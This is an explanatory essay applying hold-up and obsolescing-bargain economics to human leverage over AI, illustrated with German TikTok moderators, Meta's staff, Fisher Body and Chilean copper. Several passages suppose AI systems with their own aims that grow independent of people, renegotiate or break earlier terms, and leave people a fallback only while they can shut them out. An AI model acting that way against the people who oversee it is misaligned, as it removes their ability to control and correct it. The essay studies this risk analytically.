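# Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain as models of declining human leverage over AI

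## Bargaining power and what it means for people and AI

Bargaining power is the ability of one party to an agreement to get favourable terms from another. It depends largely on what each side would lose without a deal, and it can change after the two have signed. Economics and political economy offer two standard models of such a change. In the hold-up problem, a party weakens its own position by spending money that it cannot recover. In the obsolescing bargain, a government rewrites a foreign company's terms once the company has built its mine or oil field. Both models are relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems, and the companies that own them, still need labour, data, money, electricity and legal permission from people. If that need shrinks, people may no longer be able to get terms they could have had earlier.

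A dispute at TikTok's Berlin office shows the pattern on a small scale. In the summer of 2025 the company planned to close the department that removes harmful videos from its German-language service and give the work to AI and outside contractors. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reported that 150 of about 400 jobs in the city would be lost. The moderators' union, ver.di, said they had helped to make this possible; heise online's report on the first strike, *Berlin*, quotes its statement that "they have trained the AI themselves". The union asked for severance of three years' salary and a 12-month extension for each employee. *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs* (Desmarais, 2025) explained that the norm in German law is half a month's pay for each year of service. Under that norm, a moderator with four years'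 service could expect two months' pay, compared with the 36 months the union requested.

TikTok would not negotiate with the union ver.di. Staff struck in July and again in September, according to *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025), a factsheet from Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions. An arbitration committee set severance at a minimum of €17,000, rising with length of service, and ver.di ended its campaign without the collective agreement it had sought, according to *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

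A strike puts pressure on an employer by withholding work, but by July 2025 TikTok had arranged to get the work elsewhere, partly from AI and partly from contractors. The moderators probably owed what they did receive more to the law than to their strikes. In its answer to a parliamentary question from Wapler (2025), *Arbeitsplatzabbau in der Content-Moderation bei TikTok*, the Berlin state government pointed to the federal statute under which an employer and its works council (the elected body that represents staff) negotiate a "social plan" for layoffs. It added that platforms may decide for themselves how, and by whom, their content is moderated, and that no law requires them to leave the decision to a human. German law therefore set a minimum for what the moderators received but didn't keep TikTok dependent on them.

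A larger case followed in April 2026, when Meta told its US staff that it would record how they use their computers to train AI agents, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Meta Cut 8,000 Jobs* adds that staff could not opt out, and that more than 1,500 of them signed a petition against the recording. The magazine attributes the job cuts to the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure, so the cuts are not evidence that the recordings have replaced anyone yet. But the recordings do show employees supplying an input they cannot withhold. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas had counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI across employers by early December 2026, 21% of all cuts and up from 54,694 a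 year before. Employers may, however, name AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

### Disagreement point, surplus and the equal split

Bargaining theory puts numbers on this kind of loss. Suppose two parties can together produce something worth V. Each has a *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The stronger party could produce some fraction θ of V without the other. This fraction, which runs from 0 to 1, is its *independence*, and its disagreement point is therefore θV. Suppose also that the weaker party has nothing to fall back on, so that its disagreement point is 0. The *surplus* is what an agreement adds to the two disagreement points taken together:

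V − θV − 0 = (1 − θ)V

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties will settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains, where each side's gain is what it receives beyond its disagreement point. If the weaker party receives x, it gains x, and the stronger party gains V − x − θV. The product to maximise is

x × [(1 − θ)V − x]

The two factors add up to a fixed sum, (1 − θ)V, and the product of two such numbers is largest when they are equal. Hence

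x = ½(1 − θ)V

The weaker party gets half the surplus. The stronger party gets the other half on top of the θV it could have had anyway.

If V = 100 and θ = 0, neither side can produce anything alone and each gets 50. At θ = 0.5 the weaker party gets 25 and the stronger 75, and at θ = 0.9 the split is 5 to 95. The weaker party may do the same work equally well in all three cases, but its share falls because the other side would lose less without that work.

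A party's *leverage* is what it can make the other party lose, by withholding cooperation or by doing damage. The formula includes only the loss from withheld cooperation, which is (1 − θ)V for the stronger party. If the weaker party could also do damage worth c when talks fail, through a strike, a lawsuit or a shutdown, the stronger party's disagreement point would drop to θV − c and the weaker party would receive ½[(1 − θ)V + c]. With V = 100, θ = 0.9 and c = 20, the weaker party receives 15 instead of 5. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) applies this style of reasoning to AI and points out that such threats weaken as the stronger party becomes more productive, unless the damage grows too. If V rises to 1,000 while c stays at 20, the weaker party gets 60, which is 6% of the output instead of 15%.

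In that last example, the weaker party's share fell but the amount it received quadrupled. The weaker party receives half of (1 − θ)V, so a large enough V can make up for a high θ. For example, it receives 50 both when V = 100 and θ = 0 and when V = 1,000 and θ = 0.9. Growing independence on one side therefore makes the other poorer only if output grows too slowly to compensate. At θ = 1, the weaker party receives nothing, however much output grows.

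The equal split is an assumption. A more general version of Nash's solution gives each side a weight, which Mohseni uses to represent advantages such as patience, speed of action and the ability to commit. If the weaker party's weight is one fifth instead of one half, it gets 20 at θ = 0 instead of 50. If AI systems are the quicker and more patient negotiators, the figures above are therefore optimistic for people.

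A bargain also does not protect what a party had before bargaining began. Suppose the weaker party once lived on 30, but would keep only 10 if talks failed, because the stronger party would outbid it for land and energy. At θ = 0.8 the surplus is 100 − 80 − 10 = 10, and the weaker party ends up with 10 + 5 = 15. Both sides prefer this deal to no deal, but it leaves the weaker party with half of what it started with. Mohseni's central claim about people and AI rests on this gap between the disagreement point and the earlier baseline. The claim depends on the stronger party wanting what the weaker one has, and Mohseni accepts that people would keep their baseline if AI could get everything it wanted without touching their resources.

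### Two ways of losing leverage

The formula describes a party's bargaining position at a single moment, and the two models used in the rest of the discussion, hold-up and the obsolescing bargain, explain how that position changes over time.

Hold-up begins with a *relationship-specific investment*, which is worth much less outside the relationship it was made for. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a supplier that adapts its equipment to a single customer. The customer can then use the sunk cost to force a lower price.

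The obsolescing bargain comes from the economist Raymond Vernon, who described it in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the obsolescing bargain to the political bargaining model* (Eden, Lenway and colleagues, 2005) summarises it as a process in which the initial terms favour the foreign company, but its assets then become hostages and the host government imposes new conditions, ranging from higher taxes to outright expropriation.

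In hold-up, an investor loses leverage because it has sunk a cost, even if the other side has learned nothing. In the obsolescing bargain, the investor also loses leverage because the host learns to run the mine, which raises θ. An investor that has only been held up regains some leverage whenever its partner wants new money. The partner's need for new money gives the investor much less leverage if the partner has learned to do without the investor.

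Neither model always holds. Eden and colleagues report that many scholars of international business think the obsolescing bargain model is no longer useful, because in the many case studies foreign companies mostly kept their power and the bargains seldom obsolesced. Applying the model to AI therefore means relying on a hypothesis with a mixed record.

### Who is the investor and who is the host

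People apply these models, openly or not, to three relationships. In each, the "investor" contributes something that the "host" needs at the start but may later manage without.

| Relation | Investor | Host | What would raise the host's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI systems with aims of their own | People, who supply labour, chips, power and permission | The AI systems | Automation of the work and the supply chains that AI depends on |
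| The public and the owners of AI | The public, as workers, sources of data and customers | The companies and individuals who own the AI | AI that replaces workers, and data already collected |
| Investors and an AI developer | Those who fund the developer | The developer | Revenue of its own, or other funders |

The analogy is weakest for people and AI systems. Vernon's host state existed before the mining company arrived. People build and train the AI "host" and try to decide what it will want. Mohseni calls the result alignment, meaning the weight an AI gives to human welfare for its own sake, and treats it as separate from leverage. An AI with enough alignment would leave people more than they could get by bargaining, whereas the half of (1 − θ)V formula assumes alignment is zero. But people are worse placed than the mining company in one respect. A company that loses one concession still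 has a home country and other mines, while humanity has no other planet to withdraw to. The analogy also assumes that AI systems act as if they pursue goals of their own. Mohseni notes that if AI stays a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it.

Between the public and the owners of AI, either side can be in the position of Vernon's investor. Members of the public are in that position as workers and sources of data, since a company that has trained its model on their work may not need them again. But the public also has a government, and data centres are expensive, immovable assets on that government's territory. In that relationship the owners are the foreign company and the state is the host, so the bargain could obsolesce in the public's favour. Much then depends on whether governments keep serving people whose labour they no longer rely on. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and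 coauthors, whom Mohseni cites, doubt that they will.

The public also consists of many separate parties. Mohseni shows that if a buyer can get the same input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement point (what it would have without a deal), however badly the buyer needs the input. TikTok's use of contractors had a somewhat similar effect on the Berlin moderators. To remedy this kind of problem, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers and other producers of information should bargain jointly with the companies that build AI products.

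The relationship between investors and an AI developer is closest to the textbook case. They sign contracts that courts can enforce, and investors can hold votes or board seats, which moderators and most members of the public cannot. Hold-up describes this relationship better than Vernon's model because a developer stops depending on its first backers mainly by finding other money, and has little to learn from them. An investor who owns shares also gains when the developer prospers, so the developer's independence does not in itself hurt the investor. Evidence from such contracts is relatively concrete, but for these reasons it applies only partly to people who have neither shares nor contracts.

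### The question of timing

*Terms* here are whatever an agreement guarantees the weaker party: a share of output, a payment, a right or a veto. The weaker party can get 50 at θ = 0 but only 5 at θ = 0.9, so it seems to benefit from settling terms early, provided the agreement lasts. But by θ = 0.9 the stronger party, which receives 50 under the old terms, could produce 90 by walking away and could expect 95 from a new bargain. This is the *commitment problem*: a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms unless something other than its own interest holds it to them.

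Different views of that problem lead to four positions on timing. The first is that people should fix terms while AI systems and their owners still need them. Mohseni, for instance, recommends finding ways to bind AI to later terms before people lose the power to stop the move to systems that can do without them. The second is that people should keep control rather than trade it for promises that a stronger party could later break. The third is that people will keep enough leverage, or do well without it. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid human work may survive because the total amount of AI is limited, and the economist Robin Hanson trusts in a law that all parties accept. The fourth is to wait. Its supporters argue that nobody yet knows enough about future AI to write terms worth having, and that early terms could fix mistakes in place.

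## The hold-up problem: how a sunk investment weakens the investor

Hold-up can stop two parties from starting a project that would benefit both. Suppose a supplier can spend 60 on equipment that suits one customer and is worthless to anyone else. The two firms can together produce something worth 100, but only with the equipment. They settle the price, or reopen one they had agreed earlier, after the supplier has bought the equipment. If the talks fail, neither gets anything, so both disagreement points are 0 and an equal split gives each firm 50. The 60 does not affect the split, because the supplier has lost it whether or not the talks succeed. The supplier accepts a net result of 50 − 60 = −10, because refusing would leave it with −60. A supplier that foresees this does not buy the equipment, so the two firms miss a project that would have left them 40 better off together.

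The customer's independence (θ) stayed at 0, but half the output was still too little because the supplier paid the whole cost. Under an equal split, the supplier invests only if the project is worth more than twice its cost, so it turns down a project that costs 60 and is worth 110. If the supplier's bargaining weight is one fifth instead of one half, a project that costs 60 has to be worth more than 300. If the split stays equal but the customer learns to run the equipment, so that θ rises to 0.4, the supplier's 50 falls to 30. Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain then both reduce the supplier's return.

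"Holdup" originally meant the robbery of travellers. Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, traces how the word entered economics. By 1924 John Commons was using it for bargaining that was legal but bordered on immoral. Economists now mostly use it for the underinvestment that results when firms expect to be held up. Brooks notes that real cases are hard to identify. One reason may be that a firm that expects to be held up doesn't invest, so there is no holdup to record.

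### From many possible partners to one

Before the supplier buys the equipment, it can choose among customers and is protected by competition between them, but afterwards it has only one customer. The economist Oliver Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation", in which a market with many possible partners becomes a relationship between two parties, at least one of which would lose heavily by leaving. The buyer can also become dependent. Brooks quotes a 1976 article by Victor Goldberg about a firm that can choose among several suppliers before it builds a plant, but afterwards depends on one that competition no longer fully restrains.

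A way to measure the sum at risk comes from Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In their example, the owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and buying it cost the equivalent of $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth $1,000 a day. The *quasi-rent* is what the press earns beyond its running costs and its value elsewhere:

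5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = 3,000

A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. The first publisher can therefore push the price down to almost $3,500 and take nearly $2,000 a day from the owner. That $2,000 is the *appropriable* quasi-rent, the part a partner could capture. Without a second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

Hold-up can arise without a monopoly in the usual sense. Many firms may have been free to offer a press, and the owner may have charged a competitive price, but once the press is in place, the publisher and the owner each have some market power over the other. A newspaper has to come out every day, so an owner who threatens to withdraw the press can do great damage before a court steps in. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and can use a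 press in another city, generally do not. They also point out that the fear of hold-up is expensive even if no hold-up occurs, because firms pay for standby facilities and choose less specialised equipment to avoid depending on one partner.

### Why contracts have gaps, and who decides in them

The supplier can try to protect itself by getting a price in writing before it spends anything. There would be no hold-up problem if a court would enforce a price of 80 for the improved product under all circumstances, but contracts are incomplete. Klein and colleagues list the costs of foreseeing every contingency, detecting breaches and going to court. In their example, Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had not decided the cases, and the customers that settled had accepted substantially less than they were owed. Many breaches are also hard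 to prove. For example, a publisher can claim that business is bad, or a press owner can invent breakdowns.

Firms therefore rely heavily on the prospect of future business. A partner behaves well as long as it expects to profit more from continuing the relationship than from cheating once. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if both sides know when the relationship will end. Nothing deters cheating in the last period, so neither side trusts the other in the period before it, and so on back to the start. A partner that expects to manage without the investor soon is close to that situation, so reputation is a weak safeguard against a partner whose θ is rising quickly.

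Another approach is to ask who makes the decisions that a contract doesn't cover. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start with a publisher and a printer who have agreed on a number of copies but not on a second print run. If the book sells well, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this *residual control right*, the right to decide how an asset is used wherever the contract doesn't specify it.

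The model has two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract and make investments that no court could verify. At the second, they learn which decisions matter and can bargain over them at no cost. For instance, the manager of a power station beside a coal mine cannot list in the contract every impurity that might damage the boiler, but once ash turns out to be the problem, the two managers can easily agree on coal with less ash. They always reach the efficient decision, but ownership affects how they divide the gain, because the mine's owner can refuse to change anything until offered a high enough price. Each manager foresees this division and chooses an investment accordingly. If they split the gain equally, each gives 50% weight to what would happen if talks failed, even though talks never fail in the model.

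In the running example, suppose the supplier owns the equipment and could earn 40 with it elsewhere. The surplus from a deal is now 100 − 40 = 60, and the supplier receives its fallback plus half the surplus:

40 + 30 = 70

The supplier makes the investment because it gains 10 after subtracting the 60 it spends. The customer receives 30 instead of 50, but it would get nothing if the supplier stayed away. Any fallback above 20 would be enough to make the investment worthwhile for the supplier.

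However, a fallback encourages investment only if it comes from the investment itself. Suppose the 40 were instead income from other work that the supplier would give up to serve this customer. The supplier would then have 40 without investing and 70 − 60 = 10 if it invested, so it would not invest. The fallback would only improve its terms once it was already in the relationship.

Ownership also has a drawback, because one firm gains control rights only by taking them from another. If the customer owned the equipment, the customer could invest safely but the supplier could not. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should own both sets of assets if the other firm's returns hardly depend on how those assets are used, and that separate ownership works well if each firm depends mainly on its own assets. An owner also can't credibly promise to interfere only when it would help, because residual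 rights are by definition those nobody could specify in advance.

Oliver Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to larger groups, including employees who own nothing. Each person's leverage depends on which assets he or she could still use after leaving. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, summarises Hart's version of the argument, in which whoever owns the machines also gains power over people whose skills are worth little without those machines. By this reasoning, a content moderator whose skill is useful only with an employer's software has little leverage, however skilled he or she is.

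Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control", and they exclude rights that someone else has taken by force. People hold legal title to the chips and data centres that AI runs on. If an AI system had aims of its own, that title would give them a fallback only for as long as they could shut the system out.

### When contract terms protect an investment

Fixed prices, options and damages can each solve the hold-up problem in some cases, depending largely on who benefits from the investment. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call an investment "selfish" if it benefits the investor, for example by cutting a seller's production costs, and "cooperative" if it directly benefits the partner, for example by making the product more valuable to the buyer. The equipment in the running example is a cooperative investment.

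Suppose the contract obliges the customer to buy at a fixed price of 80. If spending 60 cuts the supplier's own costs by 100, the supplier keeps the entire saving, so it will invest. If spending 60 instead raises the product's value to the customer from 0 to 100, the supplier collects 80 whether it invests or not, so it will not invest, and a customer that foresees this will not sign the contract.

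Renegotiation complicates both cases. Suppose the contract guarantees a fraction q of the trade at a fixed price, and the parties bargain afterwards over the remainder and split the gain equally. A selfish investor keeps the whole saving on the guaranteed part and half of it on the rest, which comes to

100q + 50(1 − q) = 50(1 + q)

A cooperative investor gains nothing on the guaranteed part, because the customer already has a right to that part at the agreed price. The investor gets half the improvement on the rest, or 50(1 − q).

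| Fraction of trade guaranteed (q) | Investor's return if the investment cuts its own costs by 100 | Investor's return if the investment raises the partner's value by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contract) | 50 | 50 |
| ½ | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The investment costs 60, so a selfish investor goes ahead if the contract guarantees more than a fifth of the trade. A cooperative investor never goes ahead, and its return is highest with no contract. Hausch and Che proved a more general result, that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, contracts for cooperative investments are no better than bargaining afterwards. For selfish investments, Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) showed that a fixed-price contract signed beforehand can protect the investor even though the parties will usually renegotiate it.

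An option can protect a cooperative investment if the parties can't renegotiate it. If the customer has the right, but not the duty, to buy at 80, it will do so only if the product is worth more than 80, which is true only if the supplier has invested. The supplier then gains 80 − 60 = 20. But if the customer can let the option lapse and still negotiate, it will pay 50 instead of 80, and the supplier loses 10 again. The supplier does even worse if the customer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In an example from *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, a supplier that has already spent $8,000 accepts $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to the customer, because it would otherwise get nothing. Human subjects in laboratory games invest more often than this reasoning predicts, possibly because a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to.

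*Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (Che and Chung, 1999) ranks three kinds of damages for breach of contract by how well they support cooperative investment. *Expectation damages* give the injured party the profit it would have made if the other had performed, and they induce no cooperative investment. If production costs nothing, a customer that refuses to buy at 80 owes the supplier 80 whether or not the supplier has invested, so the supplier gains nothing by investing. *Liquidated damages*, a sum named in the contract, do better but don't reach the efficient outcome. *Reliance damages*, which repay what the investor spent and cannot recover, do best, and the paper finds that they lead to the efficient outcome if the parties can renegotiate afterwards. In the running example, a customer that walks away would owe 60, so its threat to leave no longer exposes the supplier to a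 loss.

This result is consistent with Hausch and Che, even though a contract here protects a cooperative investment, because the two cases differ in what a court can observe. Reliance damages require a court to measure the investor's spending, while the result that contracts are worthless applies where the terms cannot depend on the investment. An investor can easily produce invoices for equipment in court, but has no such record of effort and attention. Contracts can also regain their value under certain assumptions about what buyer and seller know, as Vercammen found in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*.

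The customer can also buy the equipment and place it in the supplier's factory, so that the supplier has no investment at risk. Or the supplier can invest in stages to keep the amount at risk small.

### Training an AI system as a cooperative investment

Training or equipping an AI system resembles the cooperative case. People who label data, supply computing power or demonstrate how to do their jobs increase what the system can do, and usually gain little they can use elsewhere. If the moderators' union ver.di was right that its members trained TikTok's AI, they made such an investment. Their position was also worse than the supplier's in one respect, because the customer in the example gets nothing if talks fail, while an employer can keep using a system that its staff have already trained. If the employer can produce 80 of the 100 without the staff, θ is 0.8 and the staff would receive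 10 instead of 50.

How well contracts could protect these people depends on the other party. A company that buys labour or data is answerable to courts, so its workers could ask for payment in advance or for a fixed sum if the company replaces them. They would need to ask before the training, and a group that the company can easily replace may get neither. No court could yet make an AI system with aims of its own pay damages, and a promise not to renegotiate would be hard to enforce. But people may be able to shape the system's preferences through training, and neither hold-up nor the theory of ownership allows for an investor that can do this to its partner.

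The hold-up model's main prediction, that investors will hold back, does not fit AI well, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Grossman and Hart's theory plausibly explains this. The companies investing the most own the resulting models and data centres, so they expect to control the returns. Workers who train AI as part of their jobs own none of it, but many of them, like Meta's staff, can't hold back. For them, hold-up would lead to lower pay or fewer jobs while the training went ahead as planned.

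### General Motors and Fisher Body

For decades the standard example of hold-up was a dispute over car bodies. In 1919 General Motors bought 60% of Fisher Body, the largest maker of closed car bodies, and signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6%. According to Klein and colleagues, the exclusive clause was meant to protect Fisher. Without it, GM could have waited until Fisher had bought specialised machinery and then threatened to go elsewhere. But the clause also tied GM to Fisher. Klein and colleagues say that when demand for closed cars rose sharply, Fisher charged too much and refused to build its plants next to GM's. GM bought the rest of the company in 1926. Klein later added that Fisher had deliberately used too much labour, because it earned 17.6 cents on every dollar of cost.

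Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article on why firms exist started this field, thought the Fisher Body story was false. He had considered the hold-up explanation as a student touring American factories in 1932, and businessmen had told him that contracts could handle the risk. One of the firms he visited, A. O. Smith, made car frames in a plant designed largely around GM's models, and the two companies did business for decades without merging. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000), he found that Fisher had built its new body plants close to GM's plants, and that GM had paid for at least one of them. The Fisher brothers also held senior posts at GM by the mid-1920s, which made it unlikely that they were cheating the company. Brooks, who helped Coase with the research, reports that everyone now agrees the plants were in the right places, and that there is no evidence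 of deliberate inefficiency.

In his reply, *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) conceded that the contract had worked until 1924, with 12 of Fisher's 14 new plants built near GM's, and now dated the hold-up to 1925. GM's output rose by 42% that year and by another 48% the next. The company wanted a large new body plant in Flint, beside its Buick factory. Fisher preferred to keep making the bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away, where it also supplied Chrysler. GM had to pay the extra transport and labour costs, plus the 17.6% markup. Alfred Sloan, GM's president, later testified that buying the remaining Fisher shares had been "a must".

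The contract had only four years left, so building a plant in Flint would have exposed Fisher to hold-up by GM once the contract expired. Klein accepts that this made Fisher reluctant to build, but argues that Fisher also exploited the exclusive clause to get a better deal. Brooks points out that the contract had no provision on where to build plants or who should pay for them, and that Fisher would have lost its advantage with other customers by moving to Flint. He quotes Coase, who later called the episode "a normal business dispute". Fisher's reluctance to build is good evidence for the underinvestment part of the theory. The evidence that Fisher set out to exploit GM is much weaker, since a firm protecting itself would have behaved much the same way.

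Klein later changed his account again. In *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors* (Klein, 2007), the hold-up was that Fisher got GM to pay for half of the new plants while the price formula still paid Fisher as if it had supplied all the capital. A theory defended by switching its main example from one episode to another should lose some credibility, at least as an explanation of this merger.

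Other historians of the case doubt that hold-up had much to do with the merger. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the relationship was based on trust and that the production technology was not specific to GM. They attribute the merger to GM's wish to coordinate production, secure its supply and have the brothers as executives. Freeland argues that GM was mainly afraid the brothers would leave, and also had trouble financing new plants. He does find a successful hold-up, but it happened after the merger, when the brothers worked for GM and still had knowledge that GM had not acquired with the factories.

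If Freeland is right, people can keep some leverage through specialised knowledge even after they have lost ownership of everything else. AI could remove that leverage if it can learn the same skills from recordings of people at work. Even if Fisher never abused it, the 1919 contract illustrates a risk in drafting protective terms, because an exclusive clause protects one party by taking away the other's alternatives.

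### Evidence from coal contracts

If firms anticipate hold-up, they should fix the terms of trade for longer where investments specific to the relationship are larger. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested this on 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities, which provide broader evidence than one disputed merger. A power station built next to a particular mine, or with a boiler designed for that mine's coal, has few good alternatives once it is running, and the mine may have few other customers. Joskow compared the length of the commitment each pair made at signing with the importance of such investments, and found strong support for the prediction.

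Later studies mostly support the theory. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, found that contracts in the basin were longer where mines had invested more in specific reserves and utilities had invested more in generating units designed for the coal, although another of their results went against the theory. This correlation doesn't establish that investment led to longer contracts, because firms choose the two together. A utility that already has a long contract may feel safe enough to build a specialised plant. To address this problem, Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, compared changes in coal purchasing after the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, which the contracting firms had not arranged, and also found wide support for the theory.

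These studies are better evidence than Fisher Body that firms take hold-up seriously. But they measure contract length, and a long contract shows only that the parties expected trouble without one. It does not show how often a partner without that protection would have been forced to accept worse terms, or whether firms honored their long contracts when they wanted to leave.

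## The obsolescing bargain: how host states outgrew foreign companies

A coal supplier can sue a power company that breaks a long contract, but a mining company has much less protection when a government breaks one. Thomas and Worrall (1990) point out in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* that even the international centre for settling investment disputes cannot ultimately make a government pay more compensation than it is willing to. Agreements between companies and host governments therefore last only as long as both sides prefer to keep them. Raymond Vernon's theory explains why the government's preference tends to change.

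Vernon coordinated a large research project on multinational companies at Harvard, and *Sovereignty at Bay* presented its main results. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) describes the book's thesis as a mismatch between two legitimate institutions. A multinational pursues profit for its shareholders across the world, while a government pursues many goals for its citizens inside one territory. Vernon thought this mismatch made friction inevitable, and the obsolescing bargain was his account of that friction in mining and oil. The economist Charles Kindleberger had suggested in 1969 that a host country's bargaining strength might grow over time.

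### From generous terms to new demands

The process starts with a government that has ore but lacks the money or engineers to extract it. Nobody knows how profitable a mine would be. A foreign company has the money and the skills, and could take them to another country instead, so the government offers low taxes and other favourable terms.

Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move the shafts and smelters abroad, so its threat to leave loses most of its force. If the mine does well, the uncertainty that justified the generous terms disappears too. Eden and colleagues add that the government is especially likely to become dissatisfied with the deal if the mine earns much more than either side expected and the company sends large profits home. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, and local firms appear that could replace the company. In his last book, Vernon summed up the attitude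 of host governments after a company's arrival as "What have you done for me lately?" The government asks for higher taxes or a share of the ownership, and may eventually take the whole mine.

The process can also reverse. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) writes that Vernon thought companies regained their original advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding or its efficient scale grew. In Kobrin's example, governments needed the oil companies again once the remaining reserves lay in deep water or required advanced extraction methods.

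### Four causes of the company's decline

Vernon's account combines several causes, and a company would need a different defence against each. One is that a mine cannot be moved. This is the hold-up problem, and companies usually defend against it by withholding part of their investment. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies chose technically and economically inferior designs so that they could invest in stages and always have something new to offer the government. They also mention a Canadian tar sands project that Imperial Oil cancelled in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. When work resumed, the company divided the investment into six stages.

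A second cause is that uncertainty gets resolved. Suppose a company spends 100 on each of three deposits in different countries, and only one proves worth mining. That mine has to return 300 for the company to break even. But its host government sees a company that put in 100 and took out 300, and has little reason to care about the two failures elsewhere. It may well conclude that the original terms were far too generous, even if they were fair when the parties agreed to them.

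The transfer of skills is a third cause, and the one that raises the host's independence (θ), by an amount that depends on which skills the host acquires. Moran argues in *Nuevo trato a las materias primas* that power in a raw materials industry belongs to whoever controls the stage that competitors find hardest to enter. For bananas, that stage was transport and distribution. The United Fruit Company could sell many of its plantations in Guatemala and Panama to local growers, keep control of the shipping, and leave the growers to absorb most of the swings in supply and demand. Bolivia nationalised its tin mines after the revolution of 1952, but its complex ores still had to go to smelters in England and Texas, which the former owners controlled. In copper and oil, the hardest stage was production itself, so governments that learned to run the mines and wells gained much more independence.

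The same caution applies to estimates of θ for AI. An AI system that could do all of a company's office work would still depend on whoever supplied its chips and electricity, so its independence could be low even if it had taken over most of the jobs.

Domestic politics is the fourth cause. Moran observes that politicians in these countries won power by showing that they could get more out of the big export industries than their predecessors had. A government could find it hard to justify accepting less than the most it could get, even if restraint was better for the country in the long run. Political pressure can therefore lead a government to break a bargain it would have preferred to keep. It can also delay a break if enough local voters or businesses depend on the foreign company.

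### Copper in Chile

Chile's big copper mines are the best-known example of all four causes. In *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence*, Moran (1975) used them to describe how a country that feels outsiders control its fate can decide to take over an industry, which exposes it to new dangers and opportunities. Two American companies owned the mines. Anaconda had El Salvador and Chuquicamata, the world's largest open-pit copper mine, while Kennecott had El Teniente, the largest underground one. The state's share of the companies' pre-tax profits rose from 16% in 1930 to 28% in 1940, 58% in 1950 and 69% in 1955, according to figures from Vernon that Moran reprints in his article on raw materials.

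So far this fits the theory well, but in 1955 Chile offered the companies better terms. Until then it had charged a flat 65% tax on profits. TIME's *CHILE* put the full burden, including fixed selling prices and exchange-rate penalties, at up to 85% of operating income. According to *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025), the new law taxed companies at 75% if they produced less than a threshold, with the rate falling gradually as output rose, to 50% for a company that doubled its output. If profits grew in step with output, a company that had earned 100 and paid 75 would earn 200 and pay 100, so the state would collect a third more and the company would keep four times as much.

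Chile made this offer because it wanted new investment, which only the companies could provide. Output then rose steadily, and the state's share of profits fell to 65% in 1960 and returned to 69% in 1964. But Kennecott gave up the leverage that had produced the better terms when it told the Chilean Congress that it planned no substantial new investment even with the incentives. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, writes that this announcement strengthened Chile's determination to take over El Teniente as soon as enough Chileans had the skills to run it.

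In the 1960s President Eduardo Frei's government bought shares in Chile's copper mines instead of seizing them. In 1967 it acquired 51% of El Teniente, which independent consultants had valued at $244 million. Kennecott lent the new joint venture $80 million for an expansion, continued to manage the mine and remained its sales agent. Anaconda at first refused to sell. But the American copper price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and the left argued that a fully nationalised industry would have captured the whole windfall for Chile. In 1969 Anaconda sold 51% of Chuquicamata and El Salvador, and 25% of a newer mine, for $197 million in state bonds. A new rule also gave Chile 91% of what the mines earned from a copper price above 60 cents a pound.

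These terms lasted about two years. Salvador Allende, a socialist who had promised to nationalise the mines, won the 1970 presidential election with 36.6% of the vote. In July 1971 Congress unanimously approved a constitutional amendment that gave the mines to the state and annulled the contracts of the 1960s. Allende's lawyers had chosen an amendment over an ordinary law because an amendment would override those contracts. Even the conservative opposition had said it did not object to nationalising large-scale copper mining, provided the conditions were fair.

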